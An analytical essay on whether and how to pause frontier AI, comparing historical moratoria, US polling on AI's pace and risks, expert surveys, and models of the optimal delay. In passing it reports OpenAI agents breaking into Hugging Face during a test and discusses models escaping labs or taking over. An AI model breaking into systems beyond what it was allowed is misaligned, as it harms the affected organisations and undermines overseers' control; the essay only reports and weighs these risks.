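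The votes on data centres partly support Jedlička. People organised early and in large numbers, though mostly for other reasons. But their moratoria have delayed only a small part of the construction, and at least one developer moved to a neighbouring area, as one would expect if competition usually defeats local resistance.

The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it seems. Norway earns a lot from oil and gas and is one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. That suggests a country could prepare for AI by strengthening its institutions first. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and defend it, so it isn't evidence of what would happen to a democracy that didn't need its people for anything.

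If Kulveit and colleagues are right, anyone who fears losing control of the future should also worry about automation once AI can do nearly all work. Below that level, the two concerns remain distinct. A shop that replaces two cashiers with a machine threatens only their wages. A model that escapes from a laboratory could endanger everyone before anyone lost a job to it. How soon the concerns merge depends on how much of people's political power comes from their work. Nobody has measured that, though Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make.

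Opposition to technology in general remains separate even then. Kulveit and colleagues describe competition much as Ellul described technique, but they want better forecasting tools, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. Kingsnorth would probably see all three as part of the Machine.

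## Has a single technology been halted before?

Scientists and governments have several times stopped one line of research while still supporting science in general. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) cites such cases as proof that nobody has to build AI that matches the smartest humans. The cases do show that restraint is possible, but some of the halts held much better than others.

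### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz gave up the experiment, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

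Other researchers soon moved genes between species, and in 1973 worried colleagues asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. Berg chaired the resulting committee. Its letter of July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The halt would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The 11 signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

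Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, and nobody could legally force them to observe it. Yet Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that everyone did. It helped that the field was small and got most of its money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks and compulsory showers. Scientists would also use bacteria so weakened that they could barely survive outside a laboratory.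 A few experiments remained off limits, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The full halt lasted about seven months. The NIH turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines, which it released in June 1976. For riskier work, the guidelines required a strain of *E. coli* of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. Members of Congress introduced at least 12 bills to regulate the research, but none passed. In January 1979 the NIH relaxed the rules for *E. coli* because the experiments had caused no harm, according to the library's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

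The scientists' candour led to half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety" after the conference, as Fredrickson (1991) recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He was running the NIH at the time, and some opponents went to court to stop the research altogether. But the halt ended as the scientists who called for it had intended, and biologists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. That record also means that the precautions were never tested against the kind of organism they were meant to contain.

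Commercial interests soon strained the arrangement. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach, though they eventually destroyed the material. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building its genes from chemicals, since the guidelines dealt mainly with natural DNA.

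### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, and fallout alarmed people around the world. The Soviet government announced in March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did too, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). All three countries hurried through more tests before negotiations on a permanent ban opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days afterwards, as Eisenhower complained in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958).

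The moratorium covered every kind of nuclear test, but it was based only on promises. The American promise expired on 31 December 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. The three countries did not test for another 20 months.

American and Soviet negotiators got stuck on inspections. Instruments could detect many underground explosions but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes. The Americans at one point wanted to inspect 20 suspicious tremors a year on Soviet territory, about a fifth of the total, while the Soviet Union usually offered three. If inspectors had chosen at random, a secret test would have had about a 20 per cent chance of a visit under the American plan and about 3 per cent under the Soviet one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet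 leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

Generals and weapons scientists pressed both governments to resume testing, and Khrushchev moved first, during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 30 August 1961 and began testing two days later. According to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), a US Energy Department history, it set off 45 explosions in 65 days, including the largest in history, apparently after careful preparation. The Americans had dismantled most of their testing equipment and found it slow and expensive to start again. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that a Soviet delegate later explained that his country couldn't let the United States keep its lead in weapons. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

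In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made a narrower agreement that lasted. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect without inspectors on each other's soil. They went on testing underground, and France and China, which had not signed, kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests. A 179th country recently ratified it, but it has never come into force, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The largest nuclear powers have instead kept a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s, by which time they had learned a great deal from about 2,000 explosions and had less to gain from further tests. That moratorium is now in doubt because the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights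 nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

### Viruses, embryos and mirror bacteria

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier for mammals to catch through the air. Scientists had argued about this research since 2011, when two teams altered bird flu so it could spread between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year. Accidents at government laboratories in 2014 renewed concern about it. The government's pause stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten of them continue. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department introduced a special review for risky proposals.

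The government could only ask privately funded laboratories to join the pause, and it had no power over those abroad. The review didn't settle whether the experiments were worth the risk. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for this kind of dangerous research until officials had written a new policy.

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the future child can pass on. *Trust in Science* compares the early campaign against it with Asilomar, because in both cases scientists talked informally, published a call for a ban on certain uses and then held a larger conference. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, still announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Eighteen scientists and ethicists proposed in the journal *Nature* in 2019 that countries allow no such births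 for perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. They would have let laboratory research continue.

Countries never adopted a joint moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies, but about 70 prohibit it, and Congress bars the US drug regulator from considering trials. By late 2025 nobody had announced another birth beyond the three children from He Jiankui's project, though a start-up called Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. He Jiankui's case also shows the limits of a ban that relies on punishment, because the authorities acted only after the twins were born. That limit would matter more for research on a dangerous organism, because a single escape might endanger everyone, whereas a few illegal births don't.

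In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but organisms generally use only one form of each. Biologists might one day build bacteria from the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise these mirror bacteria, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them, so they might spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, asked researchers not to build them and funders not to pay for them unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. They said work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, could continue.

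Stopping early required little sacrifice, because no company depended on mirror bacteria and the scientists thought the bacteria were at least a decade away. But the warning hasn't yet been tested on anyone who was able to build one.

### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Critics who fear that a pause would become permanent can point to Germany's nuclear exit. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium, and the country's oldest reactors shut down. That summer parliament made those closures permanent and set closing dates for the remaining plants. The law included no conditions under which a plant could stay open, so passing a safety test could not have saved the last three, which closed in April 2023.

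The moratorium was only part of the cause, though. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's government had postponed the closures months before Fukushima. Much of the public had opposed nuclear power for decades.

The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the closures after Fukushima cost about $12 billion a year. Coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and more than 70 per cent of the cost came from air pollution that killed roughly 1,100 people a year. The total depends heavily on the choice to value each death at nearly $8 million. The version published in 2022 lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still found that the costs far outweighed the benefits of avoiding accidents and waste.

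### How AI compares

| Halt | Commercial value at the time | Who had to comply | Ease of detecting a breach | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small but growing | A small research field | Hard, though colleagues talked | Better evidence on the hazards, or good containment |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Little, but great military value | Three governments | Easy in the air, hard underground | A treaty, with no plan if talks failed |
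| Virus research | Little | US-funded laboratories | Fairly easy through grant records | A new policy for reviewing experiments |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Scientists and clinics everywhere | Hard before a birth | Each country's judgement of safety and public support |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | A few specialised laboratories | Hard | Compelling evidence of safety |
| German nuclear power | High | Four companies under one government | Easy | None |

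AI is closest in commercial value to German nuclear power, the only halt in the table that closed a large, profitable business, and the government imposed that halt by law. Biologists voluntarily halted their work before there was much to sell, and the rules on gene splicing came under strain within a year of Genentech's founding. Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well where economic interests were strong. AI researchers could still follow that model for a technique that nobody sells yet, but it is probably too late to do so for frontier models as a whole.

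Few companies can train frontier models, and most of them are in the United States or China, so an agreement would be easier to negotiate than one among all the world's fertility clinics. But the nuclear moratorium had only three members and still collapsed, because each feared that the others would gain a military lead. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in reply to Sharpe that the US and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow the government, but that they would need to be much more certain of the danger if a foreign rival were competing with them.

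The largest AI training runs are fairly conspicuous, like nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but research on better algorithms is easier to hide, like a small underground test. The 1963 treaty suggests that governments can start by restricting what they can detect, but it also shows that they may then shift to work the treaty doesn't cover. A treaty that nobody can check may do worse. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar (see Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale.

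AI differs most from recombinant DNA in what it would take to end a halt. Biologists could resume work before they knew exactly how dangerous it was, because they could weaken the bacteria and measure how many survived. AI developers have no comparable measure of whether they can contain a model, and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Developers could still copy the Asilomar method if models improve in small steps, by starting with strict containment and relaxing it as evidence came in. But experiments on weaker models won't provide the evidence needed to end a halt if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can safely practise on a system strong enough to take over.

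## What do the public and AI researchers want, and why?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and large majorities want safeguards even if they slow development. Far fewer want companies to stop developing AI. Pollsters have learned much less about people's reasons, so nobody knows how many Americans fear a catastrophe, how many fear for their jobs, and how many dislike modern technology in general.

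### Is AI developing too fast?

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute, surveyed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that, when asked about the pace of AI development, 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast".

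Other pollsters get similar totals. In February, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right, 2 per cent said it was too slow and 16 per cent were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71 per cent said "too fast".

The parties may be moving apart. When YouGov asked again around the start of June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a much smaller gap than AP-NORC found in September. The pollsters' methods could explain some of the difference. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a similar split developing between 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives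 barely changed, from 45 to 44.

People may also mean different things by "too fast". In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 6 in 10 registered voters said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, almost the same share as for its development. Many people probably don't separate the release of new models from the arrival of AI in their offices and schools, which a pause on frontier models would do little to slow.

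The answer options also affect survey results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys based on random samples. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34 per cent chose good. The questions differ, but a middle answer attracts many people who would otherwise have to pick a side.

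Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because these can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, whereas Pew found 3 per cent when it asked a randomly recruited panel. YouGov also relies on volunteers, but it adjusts its samples to resemble the population. Its figures on the pace of AI are close to those from the other polls.

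### Slow down, stop or ban?

In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave Americans four options for what AI companies in the United States should do (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Thirty per cent thought the companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

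A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. Opinion may have changed since, but the answers each poll offered probably explain more of the difference. Someone content with a slowdown may support a pause when it is the only option mentioned, but choose the slowdown from a list. Quinnipiac's 30 per cent is therefore a better guide to how many people prefer a halt, and the institute's two-thirds to how many would accept one. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its results need support from pollsters with no stake in the answer.

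The institute found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite this as broad support for a moratorium and describe a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating it. But that poll, from May 2023, found that 61 per cent of respondents believed AI posed risks to humanity, which doesn't show that they wanted a ban. The institute's director, Aguirre, is one of the paper's seven authors.

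The condition in the question also makes it easy to agree. Few people would want a company to build something dangerous before anyone had shown it to be safe. But they may disagree about how much proof is enough, and a two-year ban would be a very different policy from a forty-year ban.

### How many people fear extinction?

In its September poll, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent of respondents were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, which add up to the widely reported 73 per cent. Another 14 per cent were not so concerned, and 11 per cent were not concerned at all.

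"Could potentially" sets a low bar, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can reasonably be very concerned. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent thought it *likely* that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and only about 2 per cent both named it and thought extinction likely. Some of those who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI may think that politicians can't do anything about it, or may have given an answer they don't act on. The poll also came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

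Even people worried about human survival tend to fear people misusing AI more than AI escaping human control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Limits on frontier models could reduce both dangers, but someone worried about misuse might be satisfied with strict rules on who can use a model.

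### Why do people want AI slowed?

Few pollsters ask people why they want AI slowed. AP-NORC came fairly close by asking what the government should prioritise. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People could rate both highly, and most must have done so. If exactly 80 per cent rated each highly, at least 60 per cent rated both highly.

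These figures don't show which fear comes first, and many people have both. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, was most worried that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also mentioned the killer robots in *Terminator*. In March, 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs, according to an earlier Quinnipiac release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

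Pollsters have asked more directly why people oppose data centres. In the March poll, 65 per cent of 1,397 adults opposed building one in their community, Texas Scorecard reported, with 72 per cent citing electricity costs and 64 per cent water use. These reasons match the complaints behind most local moratoria, but they give little evidence of why someone would want to stop a frontier model that a company trains far away.

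Opposition to technology in general seems much less common, though the evidence is indirect. About half of the adults in AP-NORC's poll thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, which a follower of Kaczynski or Kingsnorth would be unlikely to support. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found in August that worry about AI extends to people who use it every day. Their daily use is weaker evidence that they don't oppose technology in general, because people can come to depend on a technology they dislike.

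Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque and one of AP-NORC's respondents, sounded a little like the critics of technology when she worried that overusing AI would make people lazy and weaken their personal connections. But she thought AI was wonderful for some purposes and said its speed didn't bother her.

Pollsters could distinguish support for slowing AI from opposition to automation or to technology by asking what would end people's objections. They could ask people who say AI is developing "too fast" whether they would still object if independent experts had shown the next models to be safe, and then whether they would object if nobody lost income because of them. People who would object in both cases might oppose technology itself, or something else, such as the power of the companies.

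### Do warnings of extinction distract from other harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as reproducing bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

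According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), study participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since participants saw only headlines. It also doesn't show what happens in institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out. A voter can worry about biased software and extinction at once, but a legislative committee with time for ten hearings has to choose which dangers to cover. Groups that campaign together for a pause could therefore still compete for funding and lawmakers' attention.

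### Are other countries as worried?

Americans are more negative about AI than most of the world. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

The worry doesn't come mainly from unfamiliarity. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". But general feelings about AI are a poor guide to views on a pause. Ipsos, for example, asks people whether "products and services using artificial intelligence" make them nervous, and 63 per cent of American adults agreed in a poll that RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes. Someone can enjoy those products and still want a limit on superintelligence,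 or distrust them and have no view on such a limit.

### Would people support a particular law?

People who think AI is moving too fast may want different policies, such as a treaty, a tax on automation or a phone ban in schools. Support for a proposal can also shrink once people hear what it costs. A Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found that 37 per cent favoured a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it added $50.

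Survey questions about AI safety rarely mention what respondents might lose. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but people who think AI is already moving too fast would count slower development as a benefit. A question that mentioned lower pension returns or a longer wait for a new cancer drug would be a harder test of support.

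Most Americans still prefer caution when pollsters mention competition. Eighty-one per cent put safety above staying at the forefront of AI, and 14 per cent put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither result shows what people would want if they expected the delay to let China overtake the United States.

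Americans agree much less about who should be in charge. Fox News found voters split between the tech industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent), with 11 per cent choosing the president. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. A politician could therefore win majority support for doing something about AI but struggle to win it for any particular regulator.

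### What do AI researchers think?

The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 35 per cent thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future, 27 per cent favoured the current speed, and 38 per cent wanted faster progress. Evidently, some researchers who fear a catastrophe still don't want a slowdown.

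Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. It gave the same chance of machines being able to fully automate every occupation by 2116, even though a machine that can do every task better should be able to do every job.

Expert forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An OpenAI model had solved one by the year after the survey. The 2023 answers about pace may be equally out of date, because the researchers gave them before AI agents could do much research or break into another company's computers.

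Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers see new models earlier, but their employers' value depends on rapid progress. The 25 interviews can't show how common either view is.

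More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the letter on pacing in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but only people who agree with a letter sign it. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts on AI's future the same year, and most thought governance was failing. Their main concerns included job disruption, democratic decline and AI companies gaining power over their regulators. A pause on frontier models would at best slow job disruption, and companies would still have strong reasons to influence the officials who decided when it ended.

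## When is delay worth its cost?

Delaying more capable AI deprives people of whatever good it would have done in the meantime. It may also lower the risk of a catastrophe, if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Several economists and philosophers have tried to work out how long to wait by putting numbers on both effects. Their answers range from no delay to millions of years, partly because they disagree about whose lives to count.

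### What a year costs in lives

About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone. If we count only people alive today, a year's delay would mean 62 million deaths, or 0.76 per cent of the population. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. The delay would therefore be expected to save as many lives as it loses if it cut the risk by about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.24 per cent.

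Other assumptions mostly lower this threshold. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would result in 6.2 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and would need to cut the risk by only 0.076 points. Counting years of life instead of lives can also lower the threshold, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI would give each of them ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the threshold is a quarter of 0.76, or 0.19 points. But if AI would let everyone live for centuries, an 80-year-old would lose about as much by dying as a child would, and the threshold returns to 0.76 points.

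AI would have saved the people who die during a delay only if it had turned out well. If there is a 20 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, those people lose only an 80 per cent chance of being saved.

| What AI would do | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| End all deaths | 0.76 points |
| End all deaths, but with a 20 per cent risk of extinction at the start | 0.61 points |
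| Give ten more years to everyone who would have died | 0.19 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.076 points |
| Give ten more years to a tenth of those who would have died | 0.019 points |

Delaying AI by a year can mean a full year's additional deaths even if new medicines take years to reach patients. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths in its first year, two-tenths in its second and all of them by its tenth, starting a year late would add a tenth of a year's deaths in each of ten years. The delay would cause fewer deaths if researchers would find the same cures without the new AI. A pause on frontier models would lose only the lives that existing models could not help to save. But a count of deaths leaves out illness and poverty that AI might relieve, and including them would raise the threshold for delay.

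How long to wait depends on how much each further year reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year cuts the risk by 2 points, the second by 1.8, the tenth by 0.77 and the eleventh by 0.70. The eleventh year falls below the threshold of 0.76, so the best delay is about ten years, which brings the risk down to 7 per cent. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the best delay is about 32 years. But if research removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the first year would cut the risk by just 0.2 points, and someone who expected AI to end all deaths would not wait.

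### Bostrom's risky operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, rejects the comparison to Russian roulette made by some critics of the AI race. A roulette player can stay alive by refusing to play, whereas everyone alive today will eventually die without some great advance in medicine.

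Bostrom counts only existing people and starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. Launching then raises life expectancy if the chance of surviving the launch times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of death below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

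Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch if safety research keeps lowering the risk, since few people would have to choose between launching now and never launching. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the starting risk is 20 per cent and 9.4 years when it is 50 per cent. An early launch is best if research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, or very slow, because waiting gains little.

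The eight months are surprising, since the calculation above used the same risk and the same rate of research and gave ten years. Most of the difference comes from the death rate. Bostrom assumes that people face the same chance of dying every year, and sets it at 2.5 per cent so that they live another 40 years on average. The actual rate is now 0.76 per cent, because the world's population is fairly young and most deaths will come decades from now. With the actual rate, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 11 years, or nearer ten if one allows for today's population growing older. Bostrom's preference for short delays therefore depends heavily on a simplification that sets the death rate for the next few years at about three times its actual level.

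In Bostrom's later models, valuing distant years less and being cautious about gambling with one's life both favour waiting, while a better quality of life after the launch favours hurrying. Another model assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. In one version, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 per cent for five years. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and roughly halves the risk. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and it resembles the surgical pause that Alexander described. It works only if researchers can study the finished system safely, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

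The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, but a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

### How much is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones compares the risk of extinction with faster economic growth. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. He admits he made up the risk figure.

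An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Using the AI for a year raises all later consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent risk of losing all later years. Because each of those years is worth six times its consumption, the expected loss is equivalent to 6 per cent of later consumption. The gain is larger, so people should use the AI. If the risk were 2 per cent, the loss would be 12 per cent, and they should switch it off at once.

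As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption, so at some point they should stop running the AI. That point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

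The second assumption also caps well-being. If death counts as 0 and life in the United States today as 6, unlimited wealth would only bring people to 7. A gain of 1 is a poor reason to risk losing 6, especially since ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway.

Longer lives are a much better reason to accept the risk of extinction. In a second model, Jones treats that risk as a single gamble and calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. The table gives three cases. In the last, AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

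| Value of each further doubling of consumption | 10 per cent growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10 per cent growth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Many economists think the lower two rows describe people better. If so, almost no amount of money would justify a 10 per cent risk of extinction, but a credible prospect of doubling everyone's lifespan would. The case for hurrying therefore depends mainly on medicine and little on economic growth.

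Jones's second model also gives a strange result when people discount the future less. Their highest acceptable risk for a gamble on unlimited wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, but it rises above 90 per cent if AI also doubles lifespans. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever, and the additional people count as a benefit. In a simpler example with a constant number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. Both results assume that people who turn down the gamble never get longer lives another way.

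Jones's models concern whether to use a dangerous AI and leave out the possibility that waiting makes it safer. He notes that it may be best to wait while the risk is still falling. In a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden extended the analysis to pauses, but a coding error caused the best answer to be missed in some cases. In the corrected version, from August 2025, a pause was worthwhile in some of those cases.

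### Adopting AI slowly while learning about it

Going slowly may also let people find out whether a technology is dangerous before they depend on it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, and some industries that have switched will be unable to go back. They give the use of chatbots in secondary schools as an example of something hard to reverse.

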